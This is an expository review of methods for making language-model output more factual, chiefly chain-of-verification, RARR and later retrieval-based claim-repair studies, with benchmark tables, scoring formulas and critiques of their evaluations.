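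Two exchanges with ChatGPT illustrate why yes/no questions can fail. Asked when Fumio Kishida, a former prime minister of Japan, was born, it gave 29 July 1957. Asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it said yes. It also gave Washington as the birthplace of John F. Kennedy Jr. Asked whether he was born in Boston, it said yes, then named the Washington hospital where he was born. In both cases the model could produce the correct answer but accepted a wrong one when the question suggested it.

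The explicit comparison in factor+revise had a larger effect on biographies than hiding the draft. It raised FActScore from 63.7 to 71.4, and by the estimates above it left more supported facts (8.8 against 7.5) and fewer unsupported ones (3.5 against 4.2). So in the factored variant, the model already had the verification answers but missed disagreements and dropped confirmed facts when it rewrote the biography. Comparing one fact with one answer is easier than comparing a whole passage with a list of answers while also rewriting the passage. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this step only on biographies.

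### Does verification explain the gains?

Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that the method works because models answer narrow questions more accurately than broad ones. Their main evidence is that 17% of list entries were correct, compared with 70% of verification answers. But the verification questions were probably easier, so the gap doesn't show that the model recalls facts more accurately when it checks a claim than when it writes one.

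The model answers 70% of the verification questions correctly, but the check can catch errors at a different rate, because a wrong answer can also lead the model to reject a false entry. Suppose the draft lists a politician who was born in Chicago as a native of Boston. The model will reject the name if it correctly answers Chicago, but also if it wrongly answers Denver, since any answer except Boston contradicts the draft. When the entry is true, however, every wrong answer removes a correct name. With 30% of the answers wrong, a loss of about a third of the correct names is roughly what one would expect.

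Narrow questions still have an advantage. A model that lists people from Boston has to search its memory by city, but it can then check each candidate by asking where that person is from. The same method works whenever a different question makes a claim easier to recall. It won't help much with the year of Ilona Varga's doctorate, because the obvious verification question asks for the same fact the draft had to supply.

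The experiments also lack a control in which the model revises its draft without any verification questions. A plain instruction to remove doubtful names might also have raised precision, since most of the names were wrong and the model may have been able to identify some of them. The chain-of-verification prompts also contained more demonstrations than the baseline prompts, including examples of revised answers, which could have led the model to write shorter and more cautious answers. Comparisons between the variants mostly avoid these problems, because every variant includes questions and a revision. They suggest that the verification answers matter, though they account for only part of the total gain.

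Another weakness of FActScore is that it ignores relevance. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, studied five methods of training models to be more accurate. They found that FActScore and similar measures count any supported claim, even if it doesn't answer the prompt. When they left out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. They did not test chain-of-verification, but the Mexican–American War example shows how the problem could arise there. Both revised sentences would count as fully supported, although the answer no longer explains the cause of the war.

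### Runs by other researchers on newer models

The closest independent test of factual recall with current models found almost no benefit from chain-of-verification. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models had to give the molecular formula of a compound, the space group of a crystal (which describes its symmetry) or the energy released or absorbed when a material forms. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers compared the answers with reference databases. They used four calls per question, to draft an answer, plan verification questions, answer them and revise the draft. This matches the two-step variant if all the verification questions shared one prompt.

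| Type of value | Error rate, draft | Error rate, chain-of-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Space group | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% |

Polat and colleagues corrected the formation-energy figure because about a quarter of the revised answers used a typographic minus sign that the grading software misread, which made the method look worse. Even after this correction, the method removed only about one in eight of the wrong formulas and one in seventeen of the wrong energies. A plain instruction to criticise and revise the answer did worse on formation energy, spoiling 55 correct answers and repairing 35 wrong ones.

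Polat and colleagues blame missing knowledge, since most of the wrong formulas belonged to rare or recently reported compounds, and a model that never learned a formula can't supply it on the second attempt. When they checked the models' claims against databases and gave the models the reference value whenever a check failed, the error rate for formulas fell from 22% to 4%. When asked eight times about a rare compound, the models usually gave several different formulas. A fresh answer would therefore often have disagreed with the draft, which could have revealed a possible error but not the correct formula.

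The task also left no room for deleting doubtful details, which was the method's main source of improvement in 2023. Deleting a doubtful detail makes a biography more precise, but an answer that gives one formula has nothing else to keep. The models could still have declined to answer. Withdrawing wrong formulas would have lowered the error rate, because Polat and colleagues counted errors only among answers that committed to a value. The rate changed little, which suggests that the models rarely did this. The figures are also averages over four models with very different drafts. Qwen3-235B got 46% of the formulas wrong in its drafts, while GPT-5.5 got only about 1% wrong and so had almost nothing to correct.

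Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, report more favourable results. They compared several correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven tests, averaging over models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Chain-of-verification raised accuracy on six of the seven:

| Test | Accuracy, draft | Accuracy, chain-of-verification |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 80.8% | 83.0% |
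| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.6% | 37.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 92.2% |
| AQUA (listed under mathematics) | 61.2% | 71.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 75.1% | 79.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 72.7% | 77.0% |

The jump on GPQA warrants caution. GPQA is normally a four-option multiple-choice test, so guessing would score 25%. The starting accuracy was only 18.6%, which suggests that something other than missing knowledge lowered the scores. The second pass may simply have put answers into a form that the grader could read. The paper also reports the gain inconsistently, as 23.24 points in the text and 18.85 in the table. On HotpotQA, which depends most on remembered facts, the gain was only 2.3 points.

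It is also unclear which variant Tie and colleagues used. In their comparison on MATH, chain-of-verification used one model call per problem, which would mean that the model could see its draft throughout. It used 2,019 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) per problem, compared with 791 for a plain answer.

In a separate test, Tie and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets of answers already known to be right or wrong. With chain-of-verification, it corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. The net effect depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. On HotpotQA, where the rates were 52.1% and 6.7%, Claude's own starting accuracy was 88.3%. At those rates it would gain 6.1 points from corrections and lose 5.9 from new errors, a net gain of about 0.2 points. On GPQA, where about two thirds of its answers were wrong, the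 same calculation gives a gain of about 19 points. Claude may do worse on its own drafts, because the test answers came from several models and it may find other models' errors easier to spot.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues compared chain-of-verification with their own method, which has the model write its reasoning in separate steps, look for the first faulty step and start again from there. They tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics, science and common-sense problems. Averaged over the six sets, their method improved accuracy more than chain-of-verification did for every model except the smallest, a version of Llama 3.

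Much of that lead may come from a safeguard that restored the first answer whenever the model's check was inconclusive. Without this safeguard, the check by Samanta and colleagues made 10.9% of the correct answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the wrong ones. Chain-of-verification has no such safeguard, so one bad verification answer can lead it to replace a correct answer in the final rewrite. The comparison is weaker evidence about factual claims, because a model can redo a calculation from the information in the problem but can't work out a person's birthplace that way.

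None of these three groups tested the kind of answer on which the method has shown its best results. No one appears to have published an independent test of chain-of-verification on biographies or other long answers with models from 2025 or 2026. The explicit comparison gave the largest gain on biographies in 2023, but without such a test it is unknown whether it would still help a model that writes far fewer false claims.

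## Retrieval experiments: RARR and human-judged attribution

RARR, which Gao and colleagues developed mainly at Google in 2022, compares a draft with web pages, whereas a closed-book check can compare it only with the memory of the model that wrote it. In their tests, the edited passages kept most of their wording, and human judges found sources for more sentences than before editing. But more than half of the sentences in each test still lacked full support.

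The experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, mainly PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Current models write more accurate drafts, so the scores are now of historical interest, but researchers still run the method for comparison. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025), for example, runs it with GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

### From draft to attribution report

RARR takes a finished passage, which any model may have written, and returns a revised passage with a short list of web excerpts. Gao and colleagues call this list an attribution report. The procedure has six steps:

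1. PaLM reads the passage and writes questions about the points that need checking. It does this three times, with some randomness, and software pools the questions. A point that one list misses may appear in another.
2. Software sends each question to Google Search and fetches five pages.
3. The software cuts the pages into overlapping snippets of four sentences. A smaller model scores how relevant each snippet is to the question, and the software keeps only the best one.
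4. PaLM reads the passage, one question and its snippet. It states the answers that the passage and the snippet imply, then decides whether they agree.
5. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the wrong words and rewrites the passage with as few changes as possible. Software rejects an edit of more than 50 characters, or more than half the passage's length. If they agree, the passage stays as it is.
6. After the last question, software selects up to five snippets for the attribution report.

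RARR runs steps 4 and 5 once for each question, each time on the latest version of the passage. So if two snippets give different dates for the same event, the final passage will usually have the date from the snippet RARR processes last.

To select the snippets in step 6, the software looks for the set *A* that best covers all *N* questions:

$$\text{Cover}(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{e \in A} S(q_i, e)$$

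Here *S* is the relevance score from step 3, and only the most relevant snippet *e* in the set counts for each question $q_i$. Relevance is only a rough guide to whether a snippet supports a claim, since a snippet about Ilona Varga's education could score highly without giving the year of her doctorate.

If the model asked one question about each of the ten claims in her biography, RARR would make 13 calls to PaLM, plus one for each disagreement. It would also fetch 50 web pages. The most thorough form of chain-of-verification needs about 24 calls for the same biography but does no searching.

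Gao and colleagues' prompts all begin with an example about breathing. The draft says that the nose switches between nostrils in a process called the nasal cycle, that this happens about every 45 minutes during sleep, and that it prevents a buildup of mucus. One of the four questions is "How often do your nostrils switch?" The snippet for this question gives an average of about 2 hours and cites a small study from 2016. The agreement step detects the conflict, and the editing step replaces "45 minutes" with "2 hours" and leaves the rest unchanged.

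The new figure has a source but is probably still wrong. The snippet's wording matches a Live Science article, which gives a single average without separating sleep from waking. In the study behind the article, *Measuring and Characterizing the Human Nasal Cycle*, Kahana-Zweig, Geva-Sagiv and colleagues (2016) recorded the nasal airflow of 33 people for 24 hours. The nostrils switched about every 2.0 hours while people were awake and every 4.5 hours while they slept. The edit therefore put the waking figure into a sentence about sleep. According to the Live Science article, no one is sure why the cycle occurs, but the example leaves the claim about mucus unchanged.

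All three of PaLM's prompts include the draft, whereas factored answering would leave it out. Leaving it out should matter less here, because the answer comes from a page the model didn't write. But the draft still determines which questions the model generates, and the model processes each snippet alongside the draft's version of the answer.

### Scoring attribution and preservation

As a formula, the attribution of a revised passage *y* is the average over its sentences *s*:

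$$\text{Attr}(y, A) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{s \in y} \text{AIS}(s, A)$$

AIS, short for "attributable to identified sources", is the judge's score of 1 or 0 for the sentence, given the attribution report *A*. Preservation multiplies the judge's score for intent by the wording score, where *x* is the original passage and Lev counts the single-character edits:

$$\text{Pres}(x, y) = \text{Intent}(x, y) \times \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x, y)}{\text{length}(x)},\ 0\right)$$

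The harmonic mean combines attribution and preservation:

$$F1_{AP} = \frac{2 \times \text{Attr} \times \text{Pres}}{\text{Attr} + \text{Pres}}$$

The nasal-cycle edit changes 7 characters in a passage of 170, so preservation is 0.96. If the judges found support for three of the passage's four sentences, attribution would be 0.75 and the combined score 0.84. An editor that replaced the passage with the Live Science article would have an attribution of 1 but a preservation of 0, for a combined score of 0.

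An editor that changes nothing has perfect preservation, so it can also get a good combined score if the draft already has some support. For example, an unedited draft with an attribution of 0.35 would get a combined score of 0.52.

The judges followed strict rules about support. One example in their instructions is the claim that an animated version of *The Addams Family* first aired on September 24, 1973. The evidence confirms the year but not the day, so the whole sentence scores 0. The rules allow simple inferences. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out, which is enough to support the claim that he was 25 at the time.

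When judging whether an edit preserved the original intent, judges compared the kind and amount of information in the two passages but ignored factual differences. In their instructions, two passages about the funding of Britain's health service count as very similar, although one puts the annual budget at £176.5 billion and the other at £118 billion. This makes sense when the editor is meant to correct wrong figures, but it also means that a harmful change to a figure barely lowers the preservation score.

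### What the human judges found

Gao and colleagues tested RARR on three sets of 150 passages. PaLM wrote factual answers to real search queries from Natural Questions and chains of reasoning for multi-step questions from StrategyQA. For the third set, LaMDA answered the last question in conversations from QReCC. The paper's example passages are only a few sentences long, much shorter than the biographies in the chain-of-verification experiments.

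The judges compared RARR with two older systems, EFEC and LaMDA's research stage. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives the combined score that the original passages would have received if the system had collected its evidence but made no edits.

| Passages | Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent kept | Preservation | Combined score | Combined score without edits |
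|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 52.3 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 26.0 | 20.8 | 24.7 | 30.9 |
| | RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 | 52.3 |
| StrategyQA | EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 39.4 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 | 27.0 | 40.0 | 32.8 | 29.6 | 27.3 |
| | RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 92.6 | 84.7 | 45.9 | 39.4 |
| QReCC | EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 | 23.3 |
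| | LaMDA | 16.0 | 27.1 | 21.3 | 10.9 | 15.5 | 27.6 |
| | RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 95.6 | 78.0 | 41.5 | 23.3 |

RARR raised attribution by 8.0 points on Natural Questions, 7.0 on StrategyQA and 15.1 on QReCC. (The 15.1 comes from the paper's table, but its text gives a smaller figure.) RARR was the only system that kept the original intent in at least 90% of passages on every dataset.

EFEC reached higher attribution than RARR on all three sets, but largely by discarding text. For example, one two-sentence draft named the judge who led a pay commission in India and said when the commission was created and when it reported. EFEC cut this to one sentence saying the commission began in 2014, which scored full attribution and zero preservation. LaMDA wrote about the commission's pay recommendations instead. RARR kept both sentences and changed the report's date to match its source.

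EFEC probably behaves this way because Thorne and Vlachos trained it on single-sentence claims, so it had not learned to edit longer passages. Gao and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving EFEC the snippets that RARR had found, since Wikipedia, its usual source, did not cover all the passages. They also used EFEC's strongest version, which had learned from pairs of altered claims and their corrections. In Thorne and Vlachos's tests, this version corrected 69% of claims when given the right evidence.

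The comparison with LaMDA was less even. LaMDA's editor was trained on crowdworkers' rewrites that put no particular emphasis on keeping the original wording. It also needed a conversation as input, so for the other two sets Gao and colleagues had to insert an invented request, "Tell me something interesting", before the passage. LaMDA's low preservation reflects this difference in task rather than poor performance at the task it was trained for.

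LaMDA's attribution also scored much higher in its developers' evaluation. Crowdworkers in *LaMDA* judged that known sources supported 73.2% of its responses with factual claims, compared with 27–30% in Gao and colleagues' tests. The two evaluations used different conversations and different standards. LaMDA's evaluators could credit a claim they could verify in any known source, whereas Gao and colleagues' judges had only the evidence LaMDA had collected.

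RARR's combined score was less than 5 points higher than that of the unedited text on Natural Questions, and less than 7 points higher on StrategyQA. EFEC scored higher than the unedited text only on QReCC, and LaMDA only on StrategyQA. Much of RARR's combined score came from the support its searches found for the original text and from how little it changed that text.

### How much remained unattributed

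After RARR's edits, about 57% of the sentences on Natural Questions still lacked full support, as did 69% on StrategyQA and 72% on QReCC. The edits had reduced the share of such sentences by about an eighth on Natural Questions, a tenth on StrategyQA and a sixth on QReCC. Gao and colleagues recommend marking the unsupported parts because a reader who sees five sources under a revised passage could easily assume that they cover all of it.

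Many of these sentences may be true. A single undocumented detail makes a whole sentence count as unsupported, and remarks such as "I agree" need no source. Some facts are so obvious that few pages state them. When RARR looked for evidence that video games require electricity, it found pages about related subjects instead. It did best with distinct people, films and historical events.

To estimate what a better editor could achieve, Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the Natural Questions passages by hand until they judged every sentence attributable. Preservation was 88%, for a combined score of 93.6, compared with 57.0 for RARR. The 93.6 is an approximate ceiling because the sample was small and the researchers judged their own edits.

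On Natural Questions, RARR changed roughly a tenth of the text (its wording score was 89.6), while the hand edits changed about an eighth. Yet the hand edits brought attribution to 100%, and RARR's brought it to 43%. RARR therefore needed to find better evidence and change the right words, not just edit more freely. Gao and colleagues likewise suspect that much of the remaining improvement would come from better research.

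### Tests of the separate components

To find out which steps mattered, Gao and colleagues removed or replaced parts of RARR. They scored these variants automatically, using a model that estimates whether a snippet *e* implies a sentence *s*:

$$\text{Attr}_{auto}(y, A) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{s \in y}\ \max_{e \in A} P(e \text{ implies } s)$$

Each sentence receives the score of the snippet that supports it best. These scores correlated well with human judgments (0.74) but were too high. RARR's final attribution on Natural Questions was 53.7 by this measure and 43.4 according to the judges. Over three runs on these passages, the standard deviation was 1.2 points for attribution and 0.5 for preservation, so differences of a point or two mean little.

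The table gives attribution before and after editing, with the wording score in brackets. The first number varies because each variant collects different evidence.

| Variant | Natural Questions | StrategyQA | QReCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RARR | 44.6 → 53.7 (89.6) | 37.0 → 44.6 (89.9) | 18.4 → 28.7 (80.1) |
| No agreement check | 44.6 → 49.9 (82.6) | 37.2 → 46.3 (83.4) | 18.4 → 28.0 (71.8) |
| Whole passage as query | 45.0 → 47.1 (98.4) | 29.0 → 30.5 (98.8) | 17.8 → 18.9 (96.3) |
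| Each sentence as query | 47.7 → 51.3 (97.0) | 42.3 → 43.1 (98.8) | 15.8 → 17.4 (97.0) |
| Smaller question writer | 45.8 → 54.1 (87.8) | 36.8 → 40.2 (90.0) | 15.2 → 27.7 (76.1) |
| Smaller question writer and editor | 45.8 → 49.9 (91.0) | 36.8 → 38.2 (93.0) | 15.2 → 21.0 (71.6) |

Without the agreement check, the model had to revise the passage for every snippet, even when there was nothing to correct. The wording score fell by about 7 or 8 points on each set. On Natural Questions, attribution fell as well, which suggests that some forced edits damaged sentences that already had support. On StrategyQA, the extra edits raised attribution slightly, but the combined score stayed the same.

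The check also makes it easier for a system to leave a correct claim alone, because deciding whether to edit is a separate step. This addresses a complaint in *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) that the earlier EFEC task required systems to alter claims that already agreed with the evidence, although Thorne and Vlachos describe their task as covering supported claims too.

Searching with the whole passage worked badly because the pages it found tended not to address the doubtful details. Searching with each sentence did better, and on Natural Questions and StrategyQA its combined score was within half a point of full RARR's. It found more support for the original text than full RARR did, but editing then improved attribution much less. On StrategyQA, attribution started at 42.3 and editing added 0.8 points, while with full RARR it started at 37.0 and editing added 7.6.

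A search for a claim may tend to find pages that repeat it, which would explain this pattern. Gao and colleagues give the example of a draft that named California as the leading producer of peaches in the United States. When they searched with the sentence itself, they found an article that agreed. When they searched with RARR's neutral question about which state produces the most peaches, they found a newer article saying that South Carolina had overtaken California.

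But the draft was right and the newer article was wrong. California produced 475,000 tons of peaches in 2022 and South Carolina produced 67,400, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *California continues to lead U.S. peach harvest*. In 2024, California still produced about six times as much as South Carolina, based on figures in Clemson University's *Peaches*. A neutral question makes it easier to find evidence against a false claim, but it can also turn up a bad source that contradicts a true claim, and good wording doesn't help RARR decide which article to believe.

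Sentence queries also depended more on Wikipedia than generated questions did. When Gao and colleagues excluded Wikipedia from the search results, the combined score for sentence queries fell by 6.8 points on Natural Questions and 3.4 on StrategyQA, compared with 2.9 and 2.0 for generated questions. On QReCC, sentence queries did badly even with Wikipedia available, probably because answers in a conversation often use words like "he" and "it", and a search engine can't identify what they refer to from the sentence alone.

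The smaller model in the last two rows was a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. Using it to write the questions made little difference on Natural Questions but cut the gain from editing on StrategyQA by more than half. Using it as the editor as well reduced the gain on all three datasets. Replacing PaLM with a version of GPT-3 gave slightly better combined scores than the original system, so the method did not depend on PaLM.

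### Where the edits went wrong

Some of RARR's bad edits began with a snippet about the wrong event. In one case, RARR found a snippet about a channel that reran a television programme, and wrongly named that channel as the original broadcaster. The snippet mentioned the right programme and a channel, so it looked like an answer to the question. Comparing two answers can't catch this kind of mistake unless the model also checks that both are about the same thing.

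RARR also failed on chains of reasoning, where it corrected a false premise but left the conclusion that depended on it. Suppose the draft had said that Ilona Varga took her doctorate in 1931, at the age of 29. Changing the year to 1927 would leave her age wrong, because RARR asks about the year and edits only the words that answer the question. Correcting the age as well would lower the preservation score, because it would take more edits.

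The worked examples in the editing prompt contain similar mistakes. In one, the draft says that an Indian company started in 1854 and has a history of over 160 years. The edit changes the date to 1905 but keeps the 160 years, although a company founded in 1905 won't be that old until 2065. In another, the snippet mentions a remix of the song "Time of My Life" by the producer Michael Lloyd, and the edit names him as producer of the original. He may have produced it, but the snippet isn't evidence that he did. Including the nasal-cycle example, three of the seven edits that PaLM had to imitate are faulty. They may have encouraged the same errors in the tests, although no experiment compared them with cleaner examples.

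RARR had more trouble with other kinds of text. On summaries of news articles, its automatic attribution score fell from 18.3 to 16.9. These summaries often mention people who are not widely known, and a search for where John Doe lives can return pages about a different John Doe. On answers to everyday questions from an online forum, the score rose only from 18.5 to 18.9. Many of these answers expressed opinions, which have no obvious source.

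Some of the forum answers rested entirely on a false premise and needed a complete rewrite. The limit on large edits, which keeps the editor from changing too much of a good draft, also prevented these rewrites. EFEC and LaMDA more than doubled attribution on the same answers, though they kept little of the original wording.

RARR also tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. It could easily keep an invented prize for Ilona Varga's book, because web pages rarely say that a book did not win a prize. By contrast, much of chain-of-verification's gain in precision with Llama 65B came from deleting claims.

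### Attribution and truth

An increase in attribution does not show that a passage has become more accurate. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their definition of attribution because judging it would also require assessing the source's quality. Gao and colleagues accept the same limit. They also count a sentence as attributed if any snippet supports it, even if another contradicts it.

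Under these rules, a harmful edit can improve the scores. Suppose a draft gives the correct year for an event, but the search finds only an article with the wrong year, and RARR copies that year into the draft. The sentence's attribution rises from 0 to 1, and preservation hardly changes, because the judges ignore factual differences when they assess intent. The same would have happened in the peach example. The human judgments therefore don't show how many of RARR's edits corrected errors and how many introduced them.

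A system trained to cite its sources can still give false answers. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, which answers a question and backs the answer with an exact quotation from a web page. On a selection of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, human raters found 80% of its answers both plausible and supported. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, it gave false answers with supporting quotations. Menick and colleagues found that it could choose misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

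With retrieval, the check no longer relies on the model's memory, but it can still repeat an error in the draft. If the model learned a misconception from web pages, a search may return those same pages, and the evidence will then agree with the draft because both come from the same source.

Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the search to a collection the user trusts, which helps only if the collection covers the subject. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) criticises correctors such as RARR for relying on a single retrieval channel, because gaps and biases in that channel pass into the revision. A second search engine may add little protection, since Google and Bing search much the same web. When Gao and colleagues replaced Google with Bing, their results changed by less than 1%.

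## Later experiments on repairing claims with retrieved evidence

When a claim fails a retrieval-based check, a system can delete it, replace it with text from the source, or have a model rewrite it. In a 2026 comparison of these policies, deletion left the fewest answers with unsupported content, while rewriting kept the most claims. The checker rejected more supported claims than unsupported ones, and the system edited most of the answers in which human annotators had found no errors.

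A repair can fail because the search returns the wrong evidence, the comparison misjudges whether the evidence supports the claim, or the editing damages the text. Most experiments change more than one of these steps at once, so it is hard to tell how much each change affected the overall score.

### Three policies on the same answers

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used RAGTruth, a collection of texts that models wrote from supplied sources. Human annotators had marked the words that the sources did not support. A trained detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers, and simple rules split these into 7,926 claims. Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model, then compared each claim with the full source. Its score for a claim was

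$$P(\text{support}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

where the probabilities on the right are those the model gives to answering "Yes" or "No". The system marked the 3,014 claims with scores below 0.50 for repair.

Each answer came with its source, so the system did not have to search the web. The results therefore depend mostly on how well it compared the answer with the source and edited it. The study also measures faithfulness to the source, so a true claim fails if the source doesn't mention it.

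The removal policy deleted all 3,014 claims. The substitution policy replaced each claim with the source fragment that shared the most words with it, or deleted the claim if the fragment failed a final check. The rewriting policy used a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to write a new version of each claim, with substitution and then deletion as fallbacks.

The gate looked for numbers, dates and names that did not appear in the source, then used Qwen-2.5-32B to check the edited text again. The smaller model proposed 1,686 rewrites, and the gate accepted 913. Substitution kept another 459 claims, and the system deleted the remaining 1,642.

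Three models then judged the finished answers. An answer counted as unsupported if the judge found even one unsupported passage in it.

| | Untouched | Removal | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Judged unsupported by Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judged unsupported by Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
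| Judged unsupported by Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the policies in the same order, though with Llama as the judge, the gap between substitution and rewriting was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the percentages for Qwen and Gemma come from adding or subtracting the published differences.

Answer length probably explains part of the difference between the policies, because removal left about 5.4 claims per answer and rewriting left about 6.9. With rewriting, the checker also judged up to two replacements for each rejected claim, so it had more chances to accept a bad one.

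One claim in an answer was that a woman had been arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the prison term but not the date. Removal lost both details, while substitution and rewriting kept the prison term. In another answer, substitution replaced a claim that a restaurant's ambiance was classy and casual with a source sentence about its scattered and overwhelming menu. That sentence passed the gate because it came from the source, though it wasn't about the ambiance. Mulakkayala and colleagues count it as a kept claim, so the percentages in the table overstate how much of the original meaning was preserved.

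### How many rejected claims were wrong

The human annotations make it possible to check the comparison step separately. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to positions in the original answers, and counted a claim as unsupported if it overlapped any words the annotators had marked.

| According to the annotators | Checker passed | Checker rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 4,166 | 1,549 |
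| Unsupported | 171 | 1,035 |

The check accepted 14% of unsupported claims and rejected 27% of supported ones. Deleting every rejected claim would raise the share of supported claims from 83% to 96%, but would remove about three supported claims for every two unsupported ones.

A lower threshold would have avoided some of this loss. If the checker had rejected only claims with scores below 0.10, it would have accepted 451 more supported claims and 83 more unsupported ones. After deletion, about 95% of the remaining claims would still have been supported. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not run the repairs at that threshold. They suggest setting the threshold separately for each task, because 0.50 sent 49.6% of claims in question answering to repair but only 34.3% of claims in summaries.

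The annotators had found no errors in 176 of the 916 flagged answers, yet the system edited 83.5% of those 176, and removal cut about a quarter of their text. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, so the study can't show how many did harm. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of error correction in Chinese professional writing, measures overcorrection by counting edits to passages that contain no errors. An agent-based corrector made fewer such edits than two simpler retrieval-based methods did.

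The judges had a similar weakness and were probably too strict. Of the 176 answers in which annotators marked no errors, Qwen judged only 25.6% to be error-free, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. After claims were removed, Qwen still judged 54% of all the answers unsupported. Among the claims that could be matched, only 171 were still unsupported by the annotators' standard, and these could affect at most 19% of the answers, though the unmatched claims could raise this figure.

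Qwen-2.5-32B was both the checker and one of the judges, which may be why its scores showed the largest improvements. The ranking of the policies is therefore more reliable than the size of the differences. Nobody rated whether the repaired answers were complete or useful, so the study can't show which policy readers would prefer.

### Keeping the draft or weakening the claim

Mulakkayala and colleagues' system deletes a claim when it can't find an acceptable replacement, but other systems keep the original. *CounterRefine* (2026) describes a method for short factual answers, where deleting the claim would leave no answer. The model must keep or revise its draft and cite a piece of evidence. Software then checks any revision and returns the draft instead if the revision fails, for example because it names a person or place that doesn't appear in the cited evidence.

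*When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for questions about financial documents. Each edit must cite a retrieved passage, and a replacement must also identify the exact words it changes in the draft. If no valid edit remains, the system returns the draft unchanged. This protects true claims from bad edits, but it also preserves false claims that the checker correctly rejected.

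A system can set its threshold for deleting claims using examples whose claims people have already checked. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies this idea to answers that require several rounds of searching. The designer chooses how often all the remaining claims in an answer should be supported, and the examples determine the threshold. A stricter target usually leaves fewer claims and may leave none.

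A system could also make a claim less specific. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) cites earlier work in which this sometimes worked better than deletion in long answers. If the evidence doesn't settle whether Ilona Varga took her doctorate in 1927 or 1931, the system could write that she took it in the late 1920s or early 1930s, which still tells the reader roughly when she qualified.

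### Searching with each extracted fact

Outside experiments like the one on RAGTruth, a system usually has to find its own evidence. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested how much this requirement matters using Qwen3-32B, which could look up missing information before answering. In one case, Lucas met all three conditions of a rule, while Emma met two and her value for the third was missing. The model's reasoning included the possibility that Emma also qualified, but the model gave Lucas as the established answer without looking up her missing value.

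The experimenters replayed such cases from the same point. The model repaired every selected claim when they supplied evidence that settled the question, and none when they supplied a response with no information. This is strong evidence that the new information caused the repairs, though only in that setup. A second setup never produced the original failure.

*RARR* generates questions to find evidence, but some of these questions miss the claim that needs checking. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* gives the example of an answer saying that Mount Rainier is one of the world's most dangerous volcanoes because it is close to populated areas. A question about the mountain's height would not help check that claim.

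The paper's own method, FIDES, searches with the facts themselves:

1. A model splits the answer into sentences and replaces pronouns with names, so that "It is considered dangerous" becomes a usable search query.
2. It splits each sentence into separate facts.
3. Software searches Bing with each fact and picks one snippet in the same way as RARR.
4. A model compares the fact with the snippet and edits the answer if they conflict. In the Mount Rainier example, it changes the location from Oregon to Washington.
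5. Software groups the snippets by sentence, because different facts in a sentence may need different sources.

The paper compares FIDES with RARR on 150 questions from each of several datasets. The table gives the automatic attribution score before and after editing, with GPT-3.5 as the model.

| Dataset | RARR | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 61.9 → 64.5 | 80.1 → 79.9 |
| Mintaka | 53.9 → 62.4 | 67.1 → 68.4 |
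| Natural Questions | 50.8 → 55.6 | 66.5 → 68.1 |
| StrategyQA | 28.1 → 32.5 | 47.9 → 49.0 |
| HotpotQA | 38.4 → 51.9 | 60.8 → 61.7 |

FIDES scored higher than RARR on every dataset after editing, but its lead was larger before editing. It found more support for the original answers. Its edits changed the scores by less than two points, while RARR's edits added between 3 and 14 points.

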